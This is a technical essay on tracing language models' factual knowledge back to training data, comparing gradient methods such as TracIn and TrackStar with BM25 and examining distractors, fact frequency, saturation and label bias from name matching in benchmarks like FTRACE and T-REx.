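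TracIn can retrieve sentences that share a query's answer but not its subject, even when it uses only the gradient of the input embeddings, the layer furthest from the output. *Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the FTRACE paper, gives an example for the query "Karel van Mander I used to communicate in ___", whose answer is "Dutch". TracIn's top three sentences were about Hungarian refugees welcomed in Dutch homes, a church known in Dutch by another name, and a Surinamese poet who wrote in Dutch. The blanked word in all three was "Dutch", and none mentioned van Mander. BM25's top three sentences all mentioned him, but only one had the right label.

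Embedding gradients may also match on the answer more directly. mT5 predicts each answer token using the previous ones as input, so two examples with the same answer can involve the same embeddings. When Akyürek and colleagues added an end marker to every answer, the model had to take the whole answer as input before predicting the marker, and TracIn's MRR fell from 53.2 to 34.1. This fits the explanation, but the marker also gave every example something in common, which could lower the score on its own.

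### Same-answer distractors in FTRACE

Akyürek and colleagues had noticed that influence methods tend to retrieve examples with the query's answer, so they included 100 random examples with the same answer in each query's candidate set. They also tested a baseline called Random-Target, which gives 1 to every candidate with the query's answer and 0 to all others. Its MRR was 14.5 on the queries learned during further training, far below TracIn's, so TracIn must use more than the answer.

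The distractors make the task harder for a method that matches on answers, but they didn't cause BM25's lead, since the full corpus contains many more documents with a common answer. If anything, fixing the number of distractors understates the problem, because an answer found in 50,000 examples gets no more of them than an answer found in 100.

The final version of the paper also reports how high the methods rank candidates that match only one part of the fact. The headings of that table, "Predicate", "Subject" and "Object", appear to be in the wrong order. Random-Target selects candidates by their answer, so its score for the answer must be close to 100. The column where it scores 98.1 has the heading "Subject". In the first version of the paper, the column where it scores 98.3 has the heading "Object", which makes sense if the queries leave out the object, as the sample query from Hugging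 Face does. The other two columns fit the same shift. With the headings corrected, the MRR scores are:

| Part that must match | Random-Target | BM25 | TracIn, original training | TracIn, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fact | 14.5 | 77.6 | 62.4 | 48.6 |
| Subject | 14.7 | 79.3 | 64.0 | 49.2 |
| Relation | 63.6 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 88.7 |
| Answer | 98.1 | 88.3 | 86.5 | 99.5 |

The two TracIn columns use checkpoints from different stages: mT5's original training, and its further training on the benchmark's sentences.

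After the correction, the two numbers compared above for Germany's neighbours, TracIn's 64.0 and BM25's 79.3, are scores for the subject, not the relation. The conclusion stays the same, because a sentence about Germany's border with Denmark also matches the subject of the Poland query.

Random-Target's scores also help determine which entity the queries leave out. Random-Target matches on the missing entity, so it would often find the right subject if many queries left out the subject. Its subject score is only 14.7, so nearly all the scored queries must leave out the object, which is the entity that many facts share in N-1 relations.

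The last column for TracIn shows the preference for shared answers most clearly. A query contributes 1 to the MRR if the top result matches and at most 0.5 if it doesn't, so a score of 99.5 means that the top result had the right answer for at least 99% of queries. A whole-fact score of 48.6 means that the top result was a labelled proponent for at most 48.6% of queries. For at least half of the queries, then, TracIn's top result had the right answer but was not a labelled proponent.

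With checkpoints from the original training, TracIn did better overall and the preference was much weaker. Its answer score of 86.5 was slightly below BM25's 88.3, but its subject score was 15 points below BM25's. In this setting, TracIn falls behind because it finds the right subject less often.

### Partial matches in a web corpus

Chang and colleagues looked for the same tendency in TrackStar's results from C4. Of the passages it ranked in the top ten, 62% contained at least one significant word of the answer. The researchers suggest that these passages may raise the model's general probability of producing that answer, even when the passages don't state the fact.

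The figure is weak evidence of a preference for shared answers. It includes passages that contain the answer because they state the fact, as well as chance matches, such as a passage about United Airlines that shares a word with "United States". Chang and colleagues give no comparable figure for random passages or for BM25. BM25's figure would probably be higher, because the answer is one of its search words.

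The preference appears in some individual results but not in others. When asked for the language of *Présent*, the model wrongly answered "English", and one of the top passages for that answer was a web notice that repeats "English and All Languages" many times. Each repetition adds to the part of the passage's gradient that favours "English". But for the Munich Symphony Orchestra, where the answer was "Germany", the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The credit shares the word "Orchestra" with the subject but does not contain "Germany".

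TrackStar uses gradients from every layer except the token embeddings. In many models of this kind, the embedding matrix is also the output layer. If that is true here, the preference affects TrackStar's results only through the earlier layers, which may be why it looks weaker than in TracIn's results after further training.

### Removing what the queries have in common

TrackStar's correction for passages that merely resemble the query template can also reduce the effect of a common answer. It uses a matrix

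$$R = \lambda R_{\text{eval}} + (1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}},$$

where $R_{\text{eval}}$ summarises the gradients of the benchmark's queries and $R_{\text{train}}$ those of the training examples. Each matrix has large values along directions in which its gradients are often large. TrackStar multiplies every gradient by $R^{-1/2}$ before computing the cosine, which shrinks the components along those directions.

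The constant $\lambda$ sets how much influence the queries have. Chang and colleagues chose it to down-weight roughly the 1,000 strongest query directions out of 65,536. The resulting values were $\lambda = 0.90$ for T-REx and $0.99$ for C4, whose longer passages have larger gradients. Using the queries alone would give too much weight to directions that are rare among them.

For example, suppose 90% of a query gradient's squared length lies along a direction that represents the answer "English", and 10% along a direction specific to the subject. A document about the right subject has the same gradient, so its cosine with the query is 1. A document with the same answer but an unrelated subject matches only the "English" part, so its cosine is 0.9. If many queries have the answer "English" and the correction cuts that part's squared length to a ninth, the two parts have equal weight. The correct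 document still scores 1 but the other drops to 0.5, so small errors are much less likely to reverse their order.

On T-REx, mixing in the query gradients raised TrackStar's MRR from 0.295 to 0.365, which closed about a quarter of its gap to BM25. Chang and colleagues do not report how much of this gain came from shared answers and how much from shared templates. They had also limited how many facts could share an answer, so there was less skew to correct than in LAMA.

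The correction targets answers that are common among the *queries*, so an answer that appears in one query and a million documents keeps most of its weight unless $R_{\text{train}}$ reduces it. The correction also cannot supply information that the gradients lack. If a model's gradient contains almost no information specific to Umber Island, shrinking the "Antarctica" part leaves mostly noise.

Features specific to one relation can also keep most of their weight. For the query "Disneyland is named after", TrackStar's top passage was about Gerlaw City, which "is named after Robert Gerlaw". The benchmark has 97 relations, so the wording of any one relation may be too rare among the queries to lose much weight.

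The correction also makes a method's ranking for one fact depend on the other facts in the benchmark. Adding a few hundred queries with the answer "English" would make TrackStar give less weight to "English" in every query with that answer, even though the model and its training data are the same. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of what to downweight is somewhat subjective and note that it could be based on examples other than the benchmark's queries.

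### The same answers in keyword search

BM25 needs no such correction because it already gives less weight to words that many documents contain. An answer shared by many facts is usually a common word, while the subject's name is often rare. For the van Mander query, the sentence about Hungarian refugees matches only "Dutch" and a few ordinary words such as "in", so any sentence with his full name scores much higher.

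BM25 uses the answer as well as the subject. A sentence with both van Mander's name and "Dutch" scores higher than an otherwise similar one with only his name. But the subject largely determines which sentences reach the top, and the answer helps to order them. With a gradient method that matches mainly on the answer, the answer largely determines which sentences reach the top, and the subject helps to order them. This hurts retrieval little when few documents share the answer, but a great deal when thousands do.

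## How often a fact appears in the training text

When several facts share an answer, a tracing method has more wrong documents to reject. A fact's frequency in the training text affects how many correct documents there are and how large a gradient remains for the fact. Researchers often call this frequency "popularity", but they use the word for several quantities.

### Four measures of popularity

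| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Page views | Visits to an entity's Wikipedia page |
| Subject mentions | Times the training text names the subject |
| Fact frequency | Training documents that mention both entities of the fact |
| Labelled proponents | Documents that the benchmark marks as correct |

Page views and subject mentions describe an entity, while fact frequency and labelled proponents describe a fact. A singer may be famous by either entity measure even if only a few documents say where the singer was born.

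Page views are easy to obtain, so researchers often use them in place of counts from the training text, but the two agree poorly for rare entities. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted entity names in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the open model OLMo. The rank correlation between these counts and page views was 0.76, averaged over five types of entity. This figure overstates the agreement because, for each type, they kept only the 200 rarest and the 200 most common of 5,000 sampled entities. The correlation was 0.10 among the rare entities and 0.41 among the common ones.

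*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.35 between page views and mentions in a sample of Wikipedia text. It also counts the facts in a knowledge graph that point to each entity. ESPN and Dell Technologies each have at least 15 such facts but occur only once in the sampled text.

How often a subject is mentioned can also differ from how often a fact about it appears. Chang and colleagues took their definition of fact frequency from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022). For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Counts of either entity alone also correlated with models' accuracy, but not among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents.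 Mentions of one entity seem to predict accuracy mainly because common entities appear alongside others more often.

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) compared the measures directly in *LMEnt*. They trained models on Wikipedia text in which they had marked mentions of each entity, including pronouns and descriptions such as "the team". The number of passages that mention both entities in a fact tracked accuracy better than page views or mentions of either entity alone.

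Many documents that mention both entities in a fact don't state the fact. Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 such documents by hand and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

The number of labelled proponents can be much smaller than the fact frequency, especially if the labels and the training text come from different corpora. Chang and colleagues studied a model trained on C4, where fact frequencies range from zero to about a million passages. In their T-REx test, however, the labelled proponents are Wikipedia sentences, with an average of 2.5 per fact. A fact that appears in 100,000 training passages may therefore have only two labelled proponents.

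### Frequency and learning

Kandpal and colleagues found that whether a model knows a fact is strongly linked to how often the fact appears in its training text. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when ten training documents mentioned both the entity in the question and the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest such documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

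To test whether a fact's frequency affects accuracy, Kandpal et al. (2023) trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4 twice. For the second run, they took 100 questions from each frequency band and removed every document that mentioned both the question's entity and the answer's, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many such documents but only a little on questions with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong anyway. The experiment supports looking for a fact's sources among documents that mention both entities, but it can't show which documents mattered because it removed all of a question's documents together.

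Newer models still recall less about rare entities. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe failures on rare knowledge that persist even in larger models. *Beyond Questions* (2026), which measures popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about an entity, reports that GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.242 for the least popular group to 0.387 for the most popular. The recall of Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model, was below 0.1 in every group and varied little between them.

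Frequency does not fully determine what a model learns. Gottesman and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps. It learned roughly 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times and forgot roughly 5% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. A model can therefore learn a fact, forget it and learn it again, and a method that uses only a few checkpoints could easily miss this.

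The wording of the documents also seemed to matter. Among the most frequent facts, those the model answered correctly had more training passages that named both entities explicitly. BM25 also relies on explicit names, since it cannot match "the team" to "Buffalo Bills". The documents that best help a model learn a fact may therefore also be the easiest to find by keyword search.

### What the number of proponents does to the scores

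Suppose a method ranks candidates at random, and a query has $n$ labelled proponents and 300 distractors, roughly as in FTRACE. The chance that at least one proponent reaches the top ten is

$$1-\binom{300}{10}\Big/\binom{300+n}{10}.$$

| Random ranking with 300 distractors | 2 proponents | 83 proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one in the top ten | 6.5% | 92% |
| Expected reciprocal rank | 0.035 | 0.42 |
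| Largest possible share of proponents in the top ten | 100% | 12% |

The last row applies to any method because ten places can hold at most $10/n$ of the $n$ proponents when $n$ is above ten.

Chance matters much less when a method searches a full corpus. With 2.5 labelled proponents among 19.6 million sentences, a random top ten contains one about once in 800,000 attempts. But extra proponents still help a method that performs better than chance, because each is another opportunity to match the query. If each proponent independently had a 30% chance of reaching the top ten, the method would retrieve at least one 51% of the time for a fact with two proponents and 97% of the time for a fact with ten.

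### How uneven the counts in FTRACE are

FTRACE averages 83 proponents per query, which looks incompatible with BM25's recall@10 of 61%. Recall@10 is the share of a query's proponents found in the top 10 results, so it could not exceed 12% if every query had 83 proponents.

Part of the explanation is that the 83 are masked examples, not distinct sentences. FTRACE has 1.56 million masked examples from about 448,000 sentences, or about 3.5 per sentence. Dividing 83 by 3.5 gives about 24 sentences per query, which raises the limit on recall to 42%, still below BM25's score.

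The counts must therefore be uneven, or the tested queries must have fewer proponents than average, and probably both are true. For example, if 85% of queries had five labelled sentences and 15% had 132, the average would still be 24, but recall could not exceed 86%.

The two published figures are not enough to distinguish between the explanations. BM25's 61% covers only facts that the model learned in further training, whereas the average of 83 covers all queries. The estimate of 24 may also be too high, because sentences that state many facts have more maskings. A recall of 61% would be possible without any unevenness if every tested query had 16 labelled sentences.

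The Random-Target baseline, which ranks all candidates with the right answer equally, better indicates how many labelled sentences a typical query has. If ties break at random, 24 labelled sentences among about 100 same-answer distractors would give it an MRR of about 40. Its actual score of 14.5 corresponds to four or five labelled sentences. Most of the tested queries therefore probably have few labelled sentences, and a minority of very frequent facts probably raises the average for the whole benchmark.

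Chang and colleagues' average of 2.5 is strikingly different, even though both benchmarks take their labelled sentences from T-REx. Some of the difference comes from the choice of facts, since FTRACE uses LAMA's 31,479 queries and Chang and colleagues kept 1.2 million facts. They also required both entities to appear in the sentence itself, while FTRACE attaches some facts, such as Algeria's borders, to sentences that never mention them.

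### Rare names in keyword search

BM25's rarity weight, $\log((N+1)/N_t)$, differs greatly between obscure and famous subjects. In a corpus of 19.6 million sentences, some invented counts give these weights:

| Word in the query | Sentences that contain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Name of an obscure subject | 5 | 15.2 |
| Name of a famous subject | 100,000 | 5.3 |
| Common answer | 500,000 | 3.7 |

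For the obscure subject, a sentence of average length scores 18.9 from these two words if it contains both the name and the answer, and 3.7 if it contains only the answer. The five sentences that contain the name will normally fill the top five places, so a labelled proponent among them will have a reciprocal rank of at least 0.2, and will often rank first because it also contains the answer.

The famous subject is harder for BM25 because many sentences contain both the name and the answer, which have a combined weight of 9.0. If the two words occurred independently, about 2,550 sentences would contain both, compared with 0.13 for the obscure subject. BM25 then ranks thousands of sentences by their length and the query's other words, such as "born".

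Famous facts also tend to have more labelled proponents, which helps BM25, so the word weights alone are not enough to determine whether it does better on rare or frequent facts. When Kandpal and colleagues used BM25 to search Wikipedia for answers to questions, its recall depended only mildly on how many documents mentioned both entities. But their queries did not contain the answer, so the result may not apply to fact tracing.

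### Saturation

Frequent facts cause a different problem for gradient methods, called saturation. A model trained on a fact many times may predict it almost perfectly, and its gradient on that fact is then close to zero. As the output-layer calculation showed, the gradient is computed from the difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. When the answer's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the error on it falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and the gradient becomes about 50 times smaller.

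At any one checkpoint, a small query gradient shrinks every document's score by the same factor, so it does not change the ranking by itself. But if the model also predicts the answer easily inside a training sentence that states the fact, that sentence has a small gradient too, and a less relevant sentence that the model predicts badly can rank above it.

Scaling every gradient to unit length removes much of this effect. Suppose a question has four possible answers and the first is correct. Before the model has learned the fact, it gives each answer a probability of 0.25, and the error is $(-\tfrac34, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. Once the correct answer has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the error is $(-0.03, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01)$. This vector is 25 times shorter but points in the same direction, so its cosine with any other vector is unchanged.

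The direction can change, though, if the remaining probability falls on a single wrong answer. The error is then $(-0.03, 0.03, 0, 0)$, and its cosine with the original error is 0.82. The remaining gradient partly reflects which wrong answer is second most probable.

Normalizing gradients to unit length also helps little with long passages, because it rescales the whole passage's gradient rather than just the part from the fact. Suppose the answer contributes a gradient of length 1 in the query's direction, and the rest of the passage contributes a perpendicular gradient of length 3. The cosine with the query is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. If saturation shrinks the answer's part to 0.1, the cosine falls to 0.03. This problem is greater for TrackStar, which computes gradients over every word of a passage, than for FTRACE, which computes them only over the blanked-out entity.

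Normalising gradients causes a further problem for TracIn, which adds up scores from several checkpoints. With raw gradients, a checkpoint at which the model has already learned the fact adds very little to the total. Normalisation gives that checkpoint as much weight as one at which the model was still learning, even if most of the remaining gradient is noise.

The split between correctly and wrongly answered facts by Chang and colleagues gives some evidence of how much saturation matters in practice, since it should be stronger for the facts their model answered correctly:

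| MRR on T-REx | Model correct | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient dot product | 0.055 | 0.086 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.258 | 0.286 |
| TrackStar | 0.358 | 0.379 |
| Gecko | 0.611 | 0.641 |
| BM25 | 0.591 | 0.593 |

The score on known facts is 36% below the score on unknown ones with raw gradients and 10% below with the cosine. The smaller percentage fits the idea that normalisation removes most of the problem, but the absolute gap barely changes. Gecko, a text-embedding search, has a similar absolute gap, which saturation cannot explain because Gecko does not use the traced model. The two groups of facts must differ in some other way, and that difference could account for TrackStar's whole gap.

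### Facts learned early and late

Akyürek and colleagues tried to limit saturation in their main test by using only facts that the model learned in further training. They also tested facts that it had learned during its original training:

| MRR on FTRACE-TREx | Learned in original training | Learned in further training |
|---|---|---|
| Random-Target | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| BM25 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| TracIn, checkpoints from original training | 54.5 | 62.4 |
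| TracIn, checkpoints from further training | 64.2 | 48.6 |

The facts learned in original training had 2.5 times as many proponents on average, presumably because a model learns frequently mentioned facts first. Akyürek and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores between the two sets. It is hard to change when a model learned the facts without also changing how many documents state them.

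The extra proponents seem to belong to a minority of queries, because Random-Target's score rose only from 14.5 to 15.8. It should have risen to about 26 if every query had 2.5 times as many proponents. The warning still applies, since the sets may differ in other ways that nobody measured.

Comparing the two TracIn scores within a column avoids the problem, because both scores are for the same facts. If saturation were the main influence, TracIn should do better with checkpoints from the stage in which the model learned the facts. In both columns, it did better with checkpoints from the other stage. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that saturation is an important factor, but these results don't fit a simple version of that explanation.

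The timing of the checkpoints may explain part of the pattern. The checkpoints from original training were saved during the first fifth of that training, when the model can't have saturated on many facts. The earliest checkpoint from further training was saved after 5,000 steps, by which time the model may already have learned many of the new facts. Neither point explains why checkpoints from further training did so well on facts the model already knew.

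Another possible explanation comes from *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024). The paper proves that a simplified model stores a fact more strongly the more often the fact appears in its training data. It also shows that fine-tuning on weakly stored facts can teach a model to ignore the subject and give a generic answer that suits the relation. Strongly stored facts are less affected. If further training had the same effect on FTRACE's model, its gradients would keep more information about the subject for facts it had learned earlier, which would help TracIn find the right sentences for those facts. This is a guess, because Ghosal and colleagues studied question answering with other models and did not test attribution.

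### What TrackStar retrieves at each frequency

Chang and colleagues also grouped TrackStar's results from C4 by fact frequency, using a sample balanced across frequencies. For facts that appear in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages entailed the fact. Another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name.

For rarer facts, more of the passages matched only part of a name. For example, the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa" when asked where Alemayehu Shumye died. TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California who writes about Ethiopia, and the second was a comment on a song by Alemayehu Eshete. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned nothing about a person may guess from associations between names and nationalities. If so, the passages about other people called Alemayehu could have influenced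 the answer.

The share of entailing passages in the top ten rises from rare to moderately frequent facts partly because rare facts have fewer correct passages to retrieve. If a third of the passages that mention both entities state the fact, as in the check by Kandpal and colleagues, a fact whose entities appear together in six passages has two correct ones. Even a perfect method could then fill only 20% of its top ten with entailing passages. A fact with 300 such passages has about 100 correct ones, which is more than enough to fill the top ten. A low share of entailing passages for rare facts is therefore weak evidence that TrackStar handles them badly.

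For facts found in more than 10,000 passages, the share of entailing passages fell, and so did the share that matched an entity's name. A shortage of correct passages can't explain this drop. One explanation Chang and colleagues offer is that some of these queries are badly formed, such as "City is located in the following country", where the subject's name is also a common noun that appears all over the web. The other is saturation, where a model learns very common facts early and has little gradient left for them at the final checkpoint.

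They do not report how much each explanation contributes, or how BM25's results change with frequency. Gradients from an earlier checkpoint could help separate the two explanations. If saturation causes the drop, the drop should be smaller at a checkpoint where the model had not yet mastered the common facts, whereas badly formed queries would remain a problem at any checkpoint.

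## Names that refer to several things, and labels made by string matching

A query such as "City is located in the following country" is badly formed because its subject's name is also an ordinary word. Names also cause problems when several entities share the same name or when an entity has more than one. Benchmark builders often use names to decide which documents state a fact, so these problems affect the labels as well as the queries.

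### Shared names, extra names and ordinary words

Several parks are named "Victoria Park". In the benchmark of Chang and colleagues, the expected answer to "Victoria Park is located in the following country" is Australia. Their model answered "United Kingdom", and TrackStar's top passage for that answer describes a park in London. The answer is right for the London park, but the benchmark counts it as wrong. Chang and colleagues had removed facts with several correct answers, but that filter was presumably applied to each entity separately. It would catch a country with several neighbours but miss two parks that share a name and are in different countries.

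Giving each park its own identifier makes the labels less ambiguous but not the query, because the model receives only the name. Australia has more than one Victoria Park, so a sentence about a park other than the intended one could support the exact wording of the query and still count as an error.

One thing can also have several names. Gottesman and colleagues point out that a document may call the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team", and a search for the full name misses all three. Adding the short names to the search creates new errors, because "Buffalo" is also a city and an animal. BM25 matches single words, so "the Bills" matches one of the two words in the team's name. "Unpaid bills" matches the same word if BM25 ignores capital letters, as keyword search usually does.

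The expected answer to the "City" query is Finland, but the model answered "United States". TrackStar's top passage was about Many, a town in Louisiana, and contained the words "Many city is located in Louisiana State". Chang and colleagues count fact frequency by matching lowercase strings, which fails on names like these. Any web page that contains both "city" and "Finland" adds to the count for this fact.

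| Problem | Documents wrongly counted | Documents missed |
|---|---|---|
| One name, several entities (Victoria Park) | Those about the wrong park, if matching uses names | Those about another park that fits the query, if matching uses identifiers |
| Several names, one entity (Buffalo Bills) | Those about the city or the animal, if the search includes short names | Those that use only "the Bills" or "the team", if it doesn't |
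| Name that is a common noun (City) | Those that use the ordinary word | Few |

Names that are also common nouns distort the sample of facts too. Chang and colleagues drew up to 1,000 facts from each of six frequency bands, but the highest band, from 100,000 to a million passages, supplied only 415. A fact about something called "City" can end up in a high band even if people rarely write about that thing, and the highest band has few correctly placed facts to outnumber such cases.

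Chang and colleagues ignore names shorter than three characters because a name like "US", in lower case, would match the pronoun "us". As a result, a document that refers to the country only as "US" doesn't count as mentioning it.

### Names that give the answer away

Some names reveal facts about the things they refer to. Anyone can guess that Apple makes the Apple Watch without having read about it. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (*E-BERT*, 2020) measured how much such names raise models' scores on LAMA, the source of FTRACE's queries. They first deleted every fact whose answer appears in the subject's name. This removed 12% of all facts, but 81% of those about manufacturers, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat", and 75% of those about what something is named after.

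Personal names give subtler hints. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. To remove facts that could be guessed from a name, Poerner and colleagues queried BERT for the language, city or country in which each part of the name was common. They deleted the fact if the correct answer was among BERT's top three predictions. This filter removed 58% of the facts about native languages and 56% of those about nationality.

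They compared BERT with a version that receives a vector for the entity, learned from Wikipedia, in place of its name:

| Correct first answers | All facts | Without answers inside names | Also without revealing personal names |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| BERT with entity vectors instead of names | 29.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |

The second model's score hardly changed, so the remaining facts were not simply harder. BERT's last drop is partly a result of the filter's design, because the filter used BERT's own associations to choose which facts to delete. But the first filter uses no model, and it accounts for 6.9 of the 9 points that BERT lost.

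The labels can mislead when a model guesses from names. A model that has learned from many other products that the maker's name often comes first can answer "Fiat" without relying on any sentence about the Fiat Multipla, but the benchmark would still mark those sentences as the source. Hints from personal names may also explain some of TrackStar's odder results. For "Lars Johansson speaks the following language", with the answer "Swedish", its top passage described the birth and marriage of a Lars Johan Larsson and did not mention a language.

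FTRACE probably has fewer of these facts than LAMA does. Akyürek and colleagues kept only queries that their model got wrong before further training, and a model that could copy "Fiat" from the question would have answered that query correctly. Chang and colleagues describe no filter for names that reveal the answer, and their queries include "Disneyland is named after Walt Disney".

When the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Apple Watch is produced by Apple", the effect on BM25 depends on how strict the labels are. An ordinary query gives BM25 two separate names to match, such as "Mishal Husain" and "BBC". In the Apple Watch query, any sentence with the subject's name also contains the answer, so the answer can't help BM25 pick out the sentences about who makes the watch. If a label requires only that both names appear, "The Apple Watch went on sale in April" counts as correct,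 and BM25 only has to find the subject, which it does well. If the label requires a statement of who makes the watch, the query is harder for BM25 than an ordinary one.

When Wiland and colleagues built BEAR, they removed subjects whose names reveal the answer, using shared tokens and approximate string matching to find them. They also allowed no overlap between entity names within a relation. Judging by LAMA, the same filter would leave few facts about manufacturers in a fact-tracing benchmark.

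### How string matching gets into the labels

FTRACE matches facts by identifier, so confused names affect its labels only through mistakes in T-REx. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that T-REx contains such mistakes because much of its annotation was automated. They also warn that the queries and documents share surface forms (the strings that name an entity), which "can favor counting-based methods like BM25". Their dataset of invented facts gives each entity several names for that reason.

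Chang and colleagues rely on names more directly. T-REx attaches each fact to an abstract, the opening summary of a Wikipedia article, and they had to decide which of its sentences state the fact. They label a sentence in such an abstract if it meets either of two conditions:

- T-REx has marked the subject, the object and the words for the relation, and all three lie within the sentence. Marks on words such as "she" don't count.
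- The sentence contains at least one known name of each entity, ignoring capital letters.

They acknowledge that the second condition "slightly biases" the labels towards lexical (word-based) matching. They kept it because T-REx leaves many mentions unmarked, so many correct sentences had no label without it.

Suppose T-REx attaches the fact that an invented chemist, Anna Berger, was born in Vienna to the abstract about her. The second condition would treat three possible sentences like this:

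| Sentence | States the fact | Contains both names |
|---|---|---|
| "Anna Berger was born in Vienna." | Yes | Yes |
| "Anna Berger returned to Vienna in 1950." | No | Yes |
| "Anna Berger was born in the Austrian capital." | Yes | No |

BM25's query contains "Anna", "Berger" and "Vienna", so it ranks sentences by nearly the same criterion used to label them. It will rank the sentence about her return near the top, which counts as correct. A gradient method might rank the sentence about the Austrian capital higher, which counts as an error unless T-REx happened to mark that sentence. Ignoring "she" when labeling is easier to defend, because the methods in this test score single sentences, and "She was born in Vienna" on its own could be about anyone.

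The names seem to affect BM25's results far more than the rest of the query does. When Chang and colleagues tried two other sets of templates, including one with wordings such as "The birthplace of [subject] is", BM25's mean reciprocal rank stayed between 0.592 and 0.617.

The bias may not be large, however. The name condition applies only within abstracts that T-REx has linked to the fact. If BM25 finds a sentence elsewhere that names both entities and states the fact, the benchmark counts it as an error, so the labels can also lower BM25's score. Gecko, the text-embedding search, scored 0.620 on the same labels, slightly more than BM25. Its embeddings no doubt reflect names too, but a method can do well on this test without exact word matching.

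If false labels alone explained BM25's lead over TrackStar (0.592 against 0.365), and TrackStar gained nothing from them, they would have to supply about 38% of BM25's score. That seems high for sentences taken only from abstracts linked to the fact, but nobody has published the actual rate.

Adding missing labels, by contrast, can never lower a method's mean reciprocal rank. Labelling the sentence about the Austrian capital would narrow the gap between TrackStar and BM25 only if TrackStar gained more.

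The easiest test would be to drop the name condition and score the same rankings again. If BM25 lost much more than TrackStar, the labels would be a likely cause. But the result would be hard to interpret, because many correct sentences with both names would lose their labels too. A better test would have people read the top sentences from each method, without knowing which method found them, and decide whether each one states the fact. This would show how many of each method's top sentences had been wrongly counted as correct or incorrect. Labels from an entailment model, which Chang and colleagues use for C4, take less work but only approximate these judgments.

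### Matching entities instead of names

Gottesman and colleagues built LMEnt partly to avoid string matching. They marked about 400 million mentions of entities in English Wikipedia and linked them to Wikidata identifiers, using three sources:

- **Hyperlinks.** Wikipedia's editors add these by hand, so they are the most reliable source. But the site's guidelines recommend linking only the first mention of an entity in an article.
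- **Entity linking.** A program finds names in the text, compares their context with descriptions of possible entities, and gives the best match a confidence score.
- **Coreference resolution.** Another program groups expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Buffalo Bills", "the Bills" and "the team". The group gets its identifier from the members that the other two sources have already identified.

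Annotating the article on the quarterback Josh Allen takes more than one method. Coreference resolution connects "Buffalo" in "During his Buffalo tenure" to the team. Later in the article, entity linking matches "Buffalo" in "based in Buffalo, New York" to the city, with a confidence of 0.98. Gottesman and colleagues annotated whole articles before cutting them into 10.5 million training passages, so a passage that says only "Allen" can still have the right identifier.

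They then tested whether searching by identifier finds more correct passages than searching by name, using 1,000 entities that ranged from rare to common. The four string searches were either case-sensitive or case-insensitive and used either the entity's main name or all its Wikidata aliases. For each entity, they took up to 100 passages from each method and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each passage actually mentioned the entity. They counted the method with more accepted passages as better.

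Entity-based search did better than string search for 66.3% to 80.4% of entities, depending on the type of string search. Its precision (the share of retrieved passages that were correct) was at least 97%, even when it retrieved many passages. Precision fell to 84% for the case-sensitive string search with the main name, and to 27% for the one that ignored capitals and included aliases. Overall, including aliases made string search worse. For example, the aliases for the city of Buffalo include "The Queen City", which is also a nickname for Cincinnati.

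The search that fell to 27% is the closest to the matching Chang and colleagues use, with aliases in lower case. Their error rate should be much lower, because a document must match both entities of a fact, and a mention of the wrong "Buffalo" will rarely appear beside the right quarterback's name. The link between abstract and fact makes errors in their sentence labels even less likely. The frequency counts from C4 lack that link, so they are probably less reliable than the sentence labels.

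In LMEnt's evaluation, the judge saw at most 100 passages per entity and method, so the wins for common entities mostly reflect precision and reveal little about how many mentions each method found. The judge also accepted a passage only if it contained the entity's name or a standard part of it. Removing coreference resolution therefore made little difference to the scores, and the test hardly measures the benefit of recognising indirect references such as "the team". Gottesman and colleagues did not compare LMEnt with embedding-based search.

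They also checked 112 retrieved mentions by hand and found three errors, or 2.7%. The sample is small, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 8%. In one case the program labeled the musical work *Ansikte mot ansikte* as Ingmar Bergman's film of the same name, so LMEnt still sometimes mislabels entities that share a name. The check covered only mentions LMEnt had found, so it doesn't estimate how many LMEnt misses.

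A fact-tracing benchmark could use these annotations to find every passage that mentions both entities under any name. Passages about "the team" would become possible proponents, and "City" would no longer match every city in Finland. The added passages would not lower BM25's mean reciprocal rank, but they would probably lower its recall@10 under the 2022 definition, because BM25 often misses passages that don't use the names.

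Someone would still have to check whether each passage states the fact, since many passages mention both entities without stating it. On web text, the method would also have to work without Wikipedia's hyperlinks, although Gottesman and colleagues found that entity linking alone is still reasonably effective.

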